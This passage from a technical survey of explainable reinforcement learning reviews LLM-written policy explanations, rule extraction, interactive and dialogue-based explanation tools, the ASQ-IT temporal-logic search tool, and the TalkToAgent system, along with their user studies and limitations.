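Even with the path, when the exploring agent was heading for something more than one step away, the explanations named the right strategy 90% of the time but the right specific goal only 25% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also used agents with hand-written policies in these tests, so that they would know the agents' true intentions. A tree can probably imitate a hand-written policy more easily than it can imitate a neural network, and any mistake in the tree ends up in the explanation. The method also needs structured inputs, so it would work with the braking car's fifteen numbers but not with a camera image.

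In a user study, 29 people predicted an agent's next action, first without an explanation and then with one. With the LLM's path-based explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, enough to turn a 50% chance into 80%. The odds with the LLM's explanations were also 14 times as high as with explanations based on sample states and actions, and 18 times as high as with the path in template form. This suggests that the last two kinds of explanation were worse than none, although the paper does not test this directly. The LLM's path-based explanations did not differ significantly from those of a human expert.

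Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They showed no significant preference for path-based explanations over sample-based ones, despite the large difference in predictions. In interviews, some acknowledged that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but said it could have been right for another agent. Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark any false information or illogical reasoning. The passages they marked had no significant relation to the LLM's hallucinations (false statements it presents as fact), so users can't be relied on to catch these errors.

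*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, suggests why the LLM's text works better than a template. Both used information from the same path, but the template included unhelpful details, such as that something was "not in room". The LLM mostly picked the same features as a human expert. Selecting features this way makes the text easier to read, but it is also a risk. If a faulty car bases its braking on the colour of the sky, an LLM might omit that detail because it seems irrelevant.

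### Summaries of a whole policy

An LLM can also describe an agent's overall behaviour. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) does this without a surrogate tree. The agent plays 50 episodes, and a set of rules turns each observation and action into a short English caption. GPT-4-turbo receives all the captions, the reward so far at each step and instructions on what to look for, and writes ten summaries. A second program represents each summary as a point in space, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together, and picks the one fifth closest to the centre. Admoni and colleagues found that the summaries nearest the centre tend to be too general and those furthest away too specific.

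One of their agents has to find a key in a small grid world and unlock a door. According to its summary, the agent shows a pattern of "turning towards the nearest key or door once identified" and takes about 15 to 25 steps in successful episodes, which fits the measured average of 20.

The same summary contains at least two mistakes. It refers to 70 episodes, although the LLM received 50. The number probably comes from the prompt, which gives 70 as the maximum number of steps per episode. The agent sees every square in front of it, however far away, but the summary describes its vision as limited, so that it has to move closer to distant objects to detect them. It also recommends a wider field of vision, which would address a problem the agent does not have. This mistake may also come from the prompt, which asks the LLM to work out the agent's field of vision and adds that the agent may see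 only part of the grid. The summary mentions no failed episodes, although the agent failed to open the door in 7% of 500 test episodes.

To check the LLM's summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students with experience of training RL agents to watch videos of the agents and write their own summaries. The LLM's summaries covered 81% of the experts' points, counting partial matches as half, and the experts confirmed 82% of the LLM's points. Admoni and colleagues conclude that hallucinations were minimal, but having almost a fifth of the points unconfirmed is a lot for someone who has to decide what to fix. The experts had also seen only about two minutes of each agent, so they could confirm only that a point looked right to them, and nobody had tested it.

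GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But even a better model would have only the captions, which record what the agent observed and did. Any statement about why the agent acted is therefore the LLM's inference. Some participants in the user study did not realise this. One praised the summary for explaining why the agent seemed to turn at random moments.

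### Turning the text back into rules

It is hard to test a summary like SySLLM's, because a remark about how the agent reacts to objects as they become visible does not predict any particular action. Terra and colleagues, most of whom work at the telecoms company Ericsson, produce plainer text that a program can test. Their system works in four steps:

1. An LLM turns the user's question into a database query, which fetches the relevant recordings, such as all the moments at which the car braked.
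2. The system replaces each number with a level, such as low, medium or high. An expert can set the thresholds, or a small decision tree can find the values that best separate the agent's actions.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar moments. In each group, the system keeps the most common combinations of levels until they make up a set share of the group, 70% in most of the experiments. It then reports only those features whose level is the same in all of them.
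4. A template joins the results with "and" and "or".

If the distance was always low and the pedestrian always in the road in one group of braking moments, while the speed varied, the text would be *I brake when distance is low and pedestrian is in the road.* Unlike with Boolean minimisation, the time this method takes grows only in proportion to the number of features. Because it looks for frequent patterns, it also produces an explanation even if the agent has taken every action in every kind of situation.

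To test the text, the system treats each condition as a rule with a weight. The weight $w_{c,a}$ is the share of moments meeting condition $c$ at which the agent took action $a$. In a new state $s$, the rules choose the action with the highest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{c \in C_a} \mathbf{1}[s \text{ meets } c]\; w_{c,a}, \qquad w_{c,a} = \frac{N_{c,a}}{N_c}$$

$C_a$ is the set of conditions in the explanation of action $a$, $N_c$ is the number of recorded moments that meet condition $c$, and $N_{c,a}$ is the number of those at which the agent took action $a$. If the car braked at 170 of the 200 moments when a pedestrian was close and in the road, this condition counts 0.85 towards braking. When no condition fits, the system uses the nearest one. It can then measure how often the rules choose the same action as the agent and how well they perform the task in the agent's place.

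This test exposes weak explanations that might otherwise look convincing. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing with four possible actions, rules with only high and low levels matched the agent's action 41% of the time. Hayes and Shah's method matched it 43% of the time but needed more than twice as many conditions. Across all four of Terra and colleagues' tasks, increasing the number of levels from two to five raised average agreement from 75% to 80% and the average number of conditions from 15 to 20.

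Agreement can be misleading when one action is much more common than the others. If the braking car keeps its speed 95% of the time, the rule "never brake" agrees with it 95% of the time. Terra and colleagues therefore also report recall, which is how often the rules predict each action correctly when the agent takes it. In MountainCar, two-level rules agreed with the agent 88% of the time but had an average recall of only 63%. With five levels, both figures were 92%.

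The rules for MountainCar could complete the task, but those for CartPole and LunarLander performed poorly because a few wrong actions at critical moments were enough to spoil an episode. Leaving out rare combinations improved average agreement in the experiments, but it may make this problem worse. Emergencies are rare too, and a car's users most need to know how it behaves in one.

In the fourth task, an industrial one, the agent tilts the antennas of seven simulated mobile phone masts to give 10,000 users good reception. The system's explanations are in natural language but are not easy to understand. To explain when the agent tilts an antenna upwards, the system gives a condition that combines five measurements, including low throughput and below-medium interference, followed by several similar conditions. Its most faithful explanation of the policy contains 20 conditions.

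| Rules from | Agreement with the agent | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah's method | 72% | 10.54 |
| Terra and colleagues, two levels | 70% | 10.88 |
| Terra and colleagues, six levels | 80% | 10.10 |
| The agent itself | – | 11.08 |

Of the three sets of rules, the one that agreed least with the agent earned the most reward. High reward therefore does not prove that an explanation is faithful, since there may be several good ways to tilt an antenna.

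The agreement figures are probably somewhat too high, because Terra and colleagues calculated them from the same recordings they had used to build the explanations. In the three standard tasks, the ten test episodes also had the same starting conditions as the first ten recorded episodes, because they used the same random seeds. A stricter test would use new situations. Even perfect agreement would show only when the agent acts, not why. If pedestrians in the recordings always cross at traffic lights, rules about the lights could predict the car's braking just as well as rules about the pedestrians.

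Terra and colleagues also tried three open LLMs for the final wording: DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-32B and Mixtral-8x7B. The models left out some of the information and made mistakes in the rest, so the researchers kept the template. All three are far weaker than the best models available now. But even compared with a stronger model, a template has the advantage that every condition in the data appears in the text, so the user reads the same rules that pass the test. If an LLM rewrites the text, somebody has to test the new version too.

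### Words or pictures?

Wu and colleagues recommend natural language because it is easy to understand, but the evidence that it beats pictures is mixed. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, found that pictures worked better than language. Their system, PolicyExplainer, answers questions about an agent with a diagram in which each feature has its own line. A coloured band runs across the lines that matter for the decision, marked with the range of values that leads to it. The information comes from a decision tree that matches the agent's policy in at least 99% of states.

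Ten computer science students with little or no experience of RL used both PolicyExplainer and an interface with text from Hayes and Shah's method. They rated how easy the explanations were to understand and to process mentally, and whether the explanations increased their trust in the agent. PolicyExplainer did significantly better on all three questions. For ease of understanding, everyone gave PolicyExplainer 6 or 7 out of 7, and every rating of the text was lower. Several participants gave up on some of the texts.

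However, the two interfaces did not present the same content. Hayes and Shah's method lists every condition under which the agent takes an action, while PolicyExplainer shows at most the three most common ones. Participants could also see PolicyExplainer's other panels, such as an animation of what the agent does next. Their main complaint about the text was that it was long-winded, so a short text with the same three conditions might have done much better. Mishra and colleagues also relied on participants' own ratings and did not test whether participants understood the agent.

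In the SySLLM study, 75.5% of the 192 people who compared a text summary with a HIGHLIGHTS video thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when participants had to choose which of three short videos showed the agent that matched a summary, those given text did not do significantly better or worse than those given video. For one of the three agents, those given text were significantly more confident in their answers, though not significantly more accurate. The summaries differed in content here as well, since only the text offered an interpretation.

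Neither study can therefore show whether words or pictures are inherently better. Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison, but between two kinds of text. Their template and their LLM both started from the same decision path, but only the LLM's version helped people predict what the agent would do. This suggests that which facts an explanation selects and how it connects them matter more than whether it uses words. Admoni and colleagues propose combining words and pictures by showing a clip of each pattern that the summary describes. This would also let users check the text against what the agent did.

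### When the agent is a language model

Some RL agents are themselves language models, trained with RL to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such an agent can answer "Why did you do that?" in fluent English without any extra tool. But its answer is another output of the same network and may not describe the calculation that led to the action, so it needs testing like any other explanation.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether these explanations are useful even if they are not faithful. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer a related question. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

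The explanations raised the share of correct predictions from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations helped most when they contained a general criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes they misled people, as when GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and a participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would class police work as dangerous.

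Hong and Roth also had LLMs make the predictions. Explanations improved a weaker LLM's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Both gains were far larger than the human participants'. Researchers who use LLMs as a cheap substitute for people in such tests may therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps.

GPT-4 is an old model, and yes-or-no questions are much simpler than the tasks LLM agents now carry out, but the same kind of test would work for those tasks. Suppose a coding agent deletes a file and explains that the file was a duplicate. A developer could give the agent the same task with a file that is not a duplicate and see whether it deletes that too.

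## Letting users choose what to examine

The fourth strategy that Wu and colleagues propose is to let users choose what they want to learn about the agent. A driver can learn from LangXRL's sentence about a pedestrian what most influenced the car's decision to brake. But the driver may want to know something else, for example why the car did not brake earlier or whether it would have braked for a cyclist. Much of the case for giving users this choice comes from research on how people explain things to one another.

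### Explanation as conversation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It concludes that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, often without stating the alternative. For example, a user who asks why the car braked may want to know why it didn't keep its speed, and the answer is that it braked for the pedestrian. If they want to know why it didn't brake two seconds earlier, the answer is that it is penalized for braking early. The designer of a fixed explanation has to guess which alternative the user has in mind.

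People also adapt an explanation to what the listener already knows, which a tool that prints the same sentence for everyone cannot do. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. Some then explained the assault to a partner who supposedly knew about George's character, others to a partner who supposedly knew about the circumstances of the fight. They tended to give whichever cause the partner had not heard about.

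Giving everyone all the information doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, participants predicted a student's grades after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they also received irrelevant details about him, their predictions became less extreme in both cases. This effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the details at random, which suggests that people normally assume everything in an explanation matters.

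Miller concludes that explanations of AI systems will often have to be interactive, but don't have to be verbal. A user can ask a question by clicking on an object, and a program can answer with a picture. Most of the evidence concerns people explaining human behaviour to other people. Miller applies it to machines by arguing that people attribute human traits to them and so expect the same kind of explanation.

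For *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018) collected 398 explanation dialogues: 118 from interviews by journalists, 145 from US Supreme Court transcripts, 50 from question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and 85 from conversations with chatbots. They labelled each passage by its function, such as "why question" or "counter-argument", and used the patterns to build a model of explanation dialogue.

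In the model, a dialogue starts with a question or a claim. The explainer may ask for clarification before explaining. The listener can then accept the explanation, dispute it or ask a follow-up question. A dispute starts an argument, which may end the dialogue or lead back to further explanation. The typical dialogue contained several questions and explanations. People often argued with each other but hardly ever with chatbots.

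The choice of sources probably affected these results. Judges and journalists challenge people as part of their work, so arguments may be less common elsewhere. The chatbots were the 1960s program Eliza and entrants in a 2016 contest for human-like conversation. None of them had decisions of its own to explain.

A year later, *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on 14 people playing the board game Ticket to Ride on a computer. An assistant predicted which railway routes the opponent would build, partly by tracking the opponent's eyes, and explained its predictions in a chat window. A hidden researcher wrote the assistant's messages, but the players thought they came from a program. In one dialogue, the player rejected a prediction and said the opponent was heading for El Paso. The assistant agreed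 and gave a new prediction based on where the opponent was now looking.

The model fitted 96 of the 101 dialogues. In the other five, players overlapped steps that the model allows only in sequence, such as starting an argument while a question was still open. However, the hidden researcher followed the model's rules, so half of each conversation fitted by design. The experiment also did not test whether dialogue helped players understand the predictions better than a fixed text would.

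Practitioners certainly say that they want dialogue. Of the 26 doctors and policy researchers interviewed for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, 24 asked for it before the interviewers had raised the idea. They also agreed on several features:

| The system should... | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|
| work without commands that users have to learn | 24 |
| state how accurate its explanations are | 24 |
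| remember the conversation and allow follow-up questions | 23 |
| answer in real time | 21 |
| decide for itself which explanation method to use | 17 |

Most of the people described in the last row wanted to choose the question and let the system choose the method, which limits what "letting users choose" should mean. But they worked with models for tasks such as diagnosis and loan approval, not with RL agents, and they were imagining a dialogue system rather than reviewing one.

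### Choosing a moment and changing the input

In LangXRL, the user selects a task, drags a slider to a time step and clicks on an agent. The program displays the situation with the explanation below it. It also shows small sketches of what the agent observed at recent time steps; the more influential ones have a darker background and a thicker line. Clicking on a sketch opens a list of the information in that observation, with the important items in bold. The user can change an item, and LangXRL shows what the agent would do instead. Users with little time can press "play" to watch the episode with explanations of only the important decisions.

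Editing lets users investigate questions that masking doesn't answer, such as whether the car braked because the pedestrian was moving. A user could make the pedestrian stand still in all the recent observations and see whether the car still brakes.

Wu and colleagues do not explain how LangXRL turns an edited item back into an image for the policy. This matters because a poorly edited image could be as unlike the training images as a masked one.

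The 14 participants in the user test gave LangXRL's interface a median rating of 5.0 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for the other tool. But that tool had no interface of its own, and participants saw its explanations as plain text next to the agent's actions. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether people valued the editing, the slider or just having something to click on.

### Correcting the agent

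*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) lets users change the agent as well as question it. The agent plays a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* When it does something strange, the user pauses the game, goes back to the moment where the mistake began and asks either "Why did you do that?" or "Why didn't you do this?" For the second question, the user chooses the alternative action from a menu.

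The answer is a sentence with blanks for two features of the situation, the risk, the action and the goal. The program fills them in as follows:

- **Features:** it finds situations that the agent rates about as highly as the current one and in which it takes the same action, then picks the two features that occur most often.
- **Risk:** it looks up the agent's own estimate of how likely the action is to lead to a bad outcome, and turns the number into a phrase such as "almost certain" or "probably not".
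- **Goal:** it simulates the next two seconds of play and checks which type of reward adds up to the most.

The program also compares the agent's action with an alternative. When a user asks why the agent didn't do something else, the program searches for a change in the situation that would make the agent choose that instead.

The risk comes directly from the model the agent uses to make decisions. The choice of features is less reliable, because a feature present almost everywhere in the game could appear in the explanation without affecting the decision.

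The user corrects the agent by editing the same sentence. In one test situation, the agent ran into an enemy when there were coins above it. Its explanation was that running right was certainly safe and would make progress. One correction was to jump right instead, with the goal of killing the enemy, whenever one was at that distance and height.

The program then creates a small practice area that matches the features in the sentence. There, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the user's goal. It begins each attempt with the suggested action, then follows its old policy but sometimes acts randomly, starting at 20% of the time and increasing after each failure. Once the agent has reached the goal three times, the program calculates a new policy from this experience and uses it in every situation with the same features. The whole process takes 5 to 30 seconds.

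Arzate Cruz and Igarashi asked 13 people who were not RL experts to repair an agent that failed at three points in a game level. Twelve of them got it to finish the level, and fixing the three faults took 24.67 minutes on average. Only eight could make every change they wanted, because the agent's description of the game left out some of the things they wanted to refer to and its goals covered only a few seconds. Nine preferred to ask only "why didn't you" questions, which fits Miller's finding that people ask why one thing happened instead of another.

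For comparison, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi trained eight new agents with redesigned rewards, a standard way to correct behaviour. Training took three to seven hours per agent. Two still had all three faults, and the other six still ran into the enemy under the coins. This is good evidence for the repair method, but it does not show how much the explanations contributed, because nobody tried to repair the agent without them. A user who can test a correction within half a minute may make good progress by trial and error.

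The corrections can also have side effects. If a user tells the agent to jump right whenever an enemy is a certain distance ahead, it will also do so next to a cliff, unless the user mentioned cliffs. Two corrections with conflicting goals can interfere with each other, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi suggest letting users limit a correction to one place. The method also needs experts to design a description of the game by hand, with features such as the distance to the nearest enemy.

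### Searching recordings with ASQ-IT

LangXRL and the Super Mario system both start from a moment the user has already found. Finding that moment can be difficult if the recordings last for hours. ASQ-IT lets users describe a kind of behaviour and shows them video clips of it. Like HIGHLIGHTS, it leaves the interpretation to users, but it lets them decide which clips to watch.

Amitai and colleagues demonstrated ASQ-IT on an agent that drives a green car among blue ones on a simulated four-lane motorway. Before anyone can use the tool, the agent has to drive in the simulator while the tool records every frame. An expert also has to write a short function for each predicate. The function for "lane 1" checks whether the car's vertical position on the screen is within a certain range, and the one for "behind" checks whether another car is ahead in the same lane. The tool then stores a list of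 the predicates that are true in each frame.

The user fills in menus for three parts of a query:

- **Start:** the lane and the position relative to other cars in the first frame.
- **End:** the same for the last frame.
- **Constraint:** something that must stay the same or change along the way.

The user can leave any of them open. With 5 start positions, 5 start lanes, 6 end positions, 5 end lanes and 40 constraints, there are 30,000 possible queries. A version for the game Frogger, which also has predicates for the frog's actions, allows almost 11 billion.

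### From menus to logic

ASQ-IT translates each query into linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), a formal language for describing how things change over a sequence with an end. Engineers use this family of logics to state how a system should behave so that a program can check whether it does. A predicate by itself refers to the first frame of a clip. Four operators refer to other frames:

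| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $X\,a$ ("next") | $a$ is true in the second frame |
| $F\,a$ ("eventually") | $a$ is true in at least one frame |
| $G\,a$ ("always") | $a$ is true in every frame |
| $a\,U\,b$ ("until") | $a$ stays true until $b$ is true |

Operators can be combined. For example, $FG\,a$ means that $a$ is always true from some frame onwards. Since every clip ends, this is equivalent to $a$ being true in the last frame.

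The menus produce formulas of only a few shapes. If $s$ is the start condition, $e$ the end condition and $c$ the predicate in the constraint, the three types of constraint are:

| Menu option | Formula |
|---|---|
| $c$ stays constant | $(s \wedge c) \wedge X(c\,U\,e)$ |
| $c$ changes | $(s \wedge c) \wedge F\neg c \wedge FG\,e$ |
| $c$ changes into $d$ | $(s \wedge c \wedge \neg d) \wedge F(\neg c \wedge d) \wedge FG\,e$ |

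The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not".

Suppose a user wants to see how the car gets from the top lane to the bottom lane when there is traffic in its way. They choose "lane 1" and "behind" for the start, "lane 4" for the end, and "behind changes" as the constraint. ASQ-IT translates this into

$$(\text{lane-1} \wedge \text{behind}) \wedge F\neg\text{behind} \wedge FG\,\text{lane-4}$$

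This formula describes clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, has no car ahead of it at some point, and finishes in lane 4. The road ahead doesn't have to stay clear, so the car may be behind another one again at the end.

### Finding the clip

To search the recordings, ASQ-IT turns the formula into a finite automaton, the same kind of diagram that Koul and colleagues extracted from Atari agents. Here each internal state represents how much of the query the frames have satisfied so far. Consider this short recording:

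| Frame | Lane | Behind a car? | Progress of the forward search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | no | no possible start yet |
| 2 | 1 | no | no possible start yet |
| 3 | 1 | yes | possible start |
| 4 | 1 | yes | another possible start |
| 5 | 2 | no | constraint met, lane 4 still missing |
| 6 | 3 | yes | lane 4 still missing |
| 7 | 4 | yes | match found |
| 8 | 4 | no | not yet read |

ASQ-IT first reads forwards, using an automaton for "eventually, a clip that matches the query". The automaton accepts as soon as a matching clip ends, here at frame 7. It does not record where the clip began, and there are two possible starting points.

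ASQ-IT therefore reads backwards from frame 7 with a second automaton, which is the automaton for the query itself with its arrows reversed and its start and end states swapped. It passes frames 6 and 5 and accepts at frame 4, where the frames read so far first form a complete match. The user sees frames 4 to 7, the shortest matching clip that ends at frame 7. The search then continues from frame 8.

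The search reads each frame at most twice, so its running time grows in proportion to the length of the recordings. In theory, the number of states in the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but the menus keep the formulas short enough to avoid this. Over ten test queries, building the automaton took 1.2 seconds on average, the search 0.2 seconds and producing the video 0.4 seconds.

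ASQ-IT also sets a minimum and maximum length for clips. Without a maximum, a query about changing from lane 1 to lane 4 could return a long drive in which the car did many unrelated things before reaching lane 4.

ASQ-IT takes every clip from a recording, so it cannot show the impossible situations that users can create by editing an observation. But if a query returns no clips, users can't tell whether the agent never behaves that way or the recordings are too short. Users also have to remember that each clip matches the whole query. If they ask for changes from lane 1 to lane 4, they will see only successful ones. To find out whether the car crashes when it tries, they would have to leave the end of the query unspecified.

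### Why menus replaced free text

Before they used menus, Amitai and colleagues had participants in their first pilot studies type requests in their own words, in response to questions such as what behaviour they would consider problematic. The requests for Frogger included "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" and "The Frog can hop away from vehicles."

A program cannot search for these until someone decides exactly what they mean. The first does not specify how long the frog has to wait. The second is about an ability, and it is unclear whether a clip must show a narrow escape or just a frog and a car moving apart. Another participant asked for the frog that gets across the obstacle "the fastest", which can only be identified by comparing all the clips.

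In the next version, participants learned a template with text boxes. To see the frog cross the river without turning back, they would enter "frog before river" as the start, "down" as a forbidden action and "frog above river" as the end. These queries were much more precise, but people could still mistype them, and the format took effort to learn. Amitai and colleagues then replaced the text boxes with menus, and put all the lanes into one menu because a car can only be in one lane at a time.

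The approach comes from software verification, where engineers also struggle with temporal logic. Experts collect common patterns, and engineers pick one and fill in the blanks. The patterns in ASQ-IT came from the requests in the pilot studies.

Menus limit what users can ask. An earlier version of ASQ-IT, as Amitai and colleagues mentioned in their 2023 paper, let users specify a point in the middle of the clip. They could search for a car that zigzags from lane 1 to lane 4 and back:

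$$\text{lane-1} \wedge F(\text{lane-4} \wedge F\,\text{lane-1})$$

The search algorithm can still process this formula, but the final menus offer no way to enter it.

Participants in the usability study wished they could also specify the car's speed, its distance from other cars, the positions of those cars and the length of the clip. They were also curious about critical situations, such as obstacles, merging lanes and emergency vehicles. Amitai and colleagues respond that such requests are complex or impossible to express in LTLf. This seems too pessimistic for some of the requests. An expert could add a predicate such as "faster than 100 km/h", although users would then depend on the expert's choice of threshold. The simulator may not contain emergency vehicles, in which case no query language could find them in the recordings.

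### The usability study

To test whether people without a background in logic could use the menus, Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 participants online and analysed the answers of 38, excluding two who had finished suspiciously fast. Participants received about ten minutes of training, including short quizzes they had to pass, and could then try out the tool. The session took 32 minutes on average, and participants earned 15 cents per correct answer on top of their fee.

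Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Two asked which query could have produced a given clip, two asked which query matched a description in words, and two asked which description matched a query. On four of the questions, about 90% of participants answered correctly. On the other two, they did significantly better than guessing.

Two mistakes accounted for about 90% of the wrong answers. Some participants confused "behind" with "in front of" because they were unsure whether the menu referred to the agent's car or the other one. Others misunderstood the constraints and mostly ignored them. Menus therefore make a query unambiguous to the program, but users can still misread them. Someone who misreads "behind" will still get clips, but they will show the opposite situation. Ignoring the constraints is also serious, because they are the only part of a query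 that describes what happens between the first frame and the last.

Participants rated the tool's effectiveness significantly above neutral on three of four questions. Amitai and colleagues call the fourth result marginally significant, but they report a p-value of 0.59, which is far from significant and may be a misprint. Ratings of efficiency, meaning how much time and effort the tool takes, were about neutral. The median for each of the five efficiency questions was between 3 and 4 on a seven-point scale, and ratings on two of them differed significantly from the neutral value of 4. Many participants said that the instructions were confusing but that the tool became easier with practice. Some who failed an easy question about constraints later answered a harder one correctly.

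The study shows that most people can learn to read these queries and recognise the right one among four, but not that they can write a useful query from scratch, since the questions supplied both the behaviour to look for and the possible queries. Someone examining an unfamiliar agent has to come up with both themselves. Amitai and colleagues tested this in a separate debugging study, but with graduate students who had taken a course in AI.

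### Simple or expressive

Participants in the usability study wanted to ask about more things, but many also wanted fewer options in the interface. These wishes conflict because each new predicate makes the menus longer. The graduate students in the debugging study mostly wanted more options, including additional predicates, several constraints at once, a "not in" option and the return of the point in the middle of the clip. The right number of options therefore seems to depend on the user. An interface with a simple default and an advanced mode could serve both groups without changes to ASQ-IT's search algorithm.

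An expressive interface is of little use to people who don't know what to ask. Wu and colleagues found that some participants did not know how to edit observations effectively in LangXRL. In long episodes, they often did not know which item to change first, which lowered their ratings of the tool's usefulness. Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to the number of observations that can affect an RL agent's decision.

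They propose a layered interface that would initially show only the factors LangXRL identifies as most influential. Each time users changed something, the interface would add a branch to a tree diagram, so they could see what they had already tried and return to an earlier point. They have not built or tested this interface. Amitai and colleagues instead suggest that users first watch a HIGHLIGHTS summary and then use ASQ-IT to investigate whatever looks odd.

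Both proposals would help newcomers, but the tool would set where users begin. Causes that LangXRL misses because they mask each other would be absent from the top layer, and a HIGHLIGHTS summary may omit a poor agent's worst failures. Users should therefore be able to start elsewhere, for instance with a few randomly chosen clips.

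## Answering free-text questions

ASQ-IT's users can ask only the questions its menus offer. An LLM can remove this limit by translating ordinary questions into commands for explanation tools. Suppose a passenger of the braking car types "Why didn't it brake sooner?" The LLM classifies this as a question about an alternative action and calls a simulation tool, passing it the action (full braking) and the time (half a second before the car actually braked). The tool runs the simulator with this change and returns the new stopping position and the penalties, which the LLM puts into a sentence.

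In this design, the LLM handles the wording of the question and the answer, while the facts come from running the agent. Terra and colleagues used an LLM to turn questions into database queries but did not give it the recordings themselves. They argue that LLMs are made for text and that processing long lists of numbers takes a lot of resources.

### What happens without tools

One could also give an LLM a description of the situation and ask it directly why the agent acted as it did. The answer might be right, but it would not be based on how the agent actually makes decisions.

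In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested whether LLMs get the facts behind such answers right. For example, the explanation "The agent went left because the right was dangerous" is false if the right was safe. They used seven small environments, including a slippery grid and a river-crossing puzzle, for which probabilistic model checking can calculate exact answers. This technique covers every state the agent can reach and computes, for example, the highest possible chance of reaching the goal. The LLMs had to identify the best action, determine whether a group of states contained a dead end, or pick the safer of two states.

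A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized model 70%, while a model with one billion parameters did worse than guessing. The tests were deliberately weighted towards difficult cases, but they covered only the environment and the best way to act in it. An LLM that passed them all could still be wrong about why a faulty agent acted differently.

LLMs may also rely on what they remember about a task when they explain an agent's behaviour. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues gave three LLMs the last 50 steps of failed landings in LunarLander and asked what had gone wrong. They then hid the game's name and reversed the description of the state. The explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, which suggests that these models had partly relied on memory of a well-known game. DeepSeek-R1's explanations became more correct, and the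 differences were modest. GPT-5 graded all the explanations, including its own, although one of the researchers checked the grades. A company's own control system would be even less familiar to an LLM than the disguised LunarLander.

### TalkToAgent

TalkToAgent, the system that Kim and colleagues built, uses GPT-4.1 in five roles, each with its own instructions:

- The **coordinator** reads the question and picks a tool and its arguments. If no tool fits, it returns an error.
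- The **coder** writes any program code that the tool needs.
- The **evaluator** checks whether the code does what the user asked for.
- The **debugger** reads error messages and advises the coder.
- The **explainer** describes the result in words, next to a chart.

Kim and colleagues tested it on an agent that controls four connected water tanks. Two pumps supply the water, which drains from two upper tanks into two lower ones. Every 20 seconds the agent sets the voltage of both pumps to keep the lower tanks at their target levels. Because the tanks are connected, correcting one level can disturb the other, and a level sometimes moves the wrong way at first.

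For questions about **feature importance**, such as which measurement mattered most, TalkToAgent uses an existing method, DeepSHAP. DeepSHAP compares the network's output for the current input with its output for an average input and divides the difference among the input values. If the network sets a pump to 6 volts now and would set it to 4 for an average input, DeepSHAP might attribute 1.5 of the extra 2 volts to the level in one tank and 0.5 to the level in another. In one published example, the voltage of pump 1 depended most on how far tank 2 was from its target.

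To answer questions about **expected outcomes**, the system uses the simulator and the rewritten reward code to show future rewards by type and time. The tank agent's reward includes a penalty for how far each lower tank's level is from its target and a small penalty for abrupt voltage changes.

**Counterfactual** questions come in three kinds:

| Kind | Example | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
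| Action | What if we set pump 1 to 2.5 volts? | Holds this voltage for a chosen period |
| Behaviour | Why not control the tanks more conservatively? | Smooths or exaggerates the agent's actions |
| Policy | Why not use an on-off controller? | Runs a new controller that the coder writes |

In the examples, the change lasts 200 seconds, or ten decisions, before the original policy resumes. This makes its effect easier to see than in COViz, which changes only one action.

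### Turning "conservative" into a number

For behaviour questions, the coordinator translates a word such as "conservative", "calm" or "bold" into a number $\alpha$. The tool then calculates new actions from the agent's original ones:

$$a^{\text{new}}_t = a^{\text{new}}_{t-1} + \alpha\,(a_t - a^{\text{new}}_{t-1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$. If $\alpha$ is 1, the new actions equal the original ones. A value between 0 and 1 makes them change more slowly, which is how TalkToAgent interprets "conservative". A value above 1 makes them overshoot, which it treats as "aggressive". Suppose a pump is running at 4 volts and the agent raises it to 8:

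| Step | Agent | Conservative ($\alpha = 0.3$) | Aggressive ($\alpha = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 5.20 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 6.04 | 7.00 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 6.63 | 8.50 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 7.04 | 7.75 |

At the first step, the conservative controller covers 30% of the four-volt gap, which takes it to 5.2 volts. At the next step it covers 30% of the remaining 2.8 volts, and so on.

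"Opposite" behaviour needs a different formula, because with $\alpha = -1$ the gap would double at every step. TalkToAgent instead measures changes from the starting value: $a^{\text{new}}_t = a_0 + \alpha(a_t - a_0)$. If the agent goes from 4 volts to 6, the opposite controller goes from 4 to 2.

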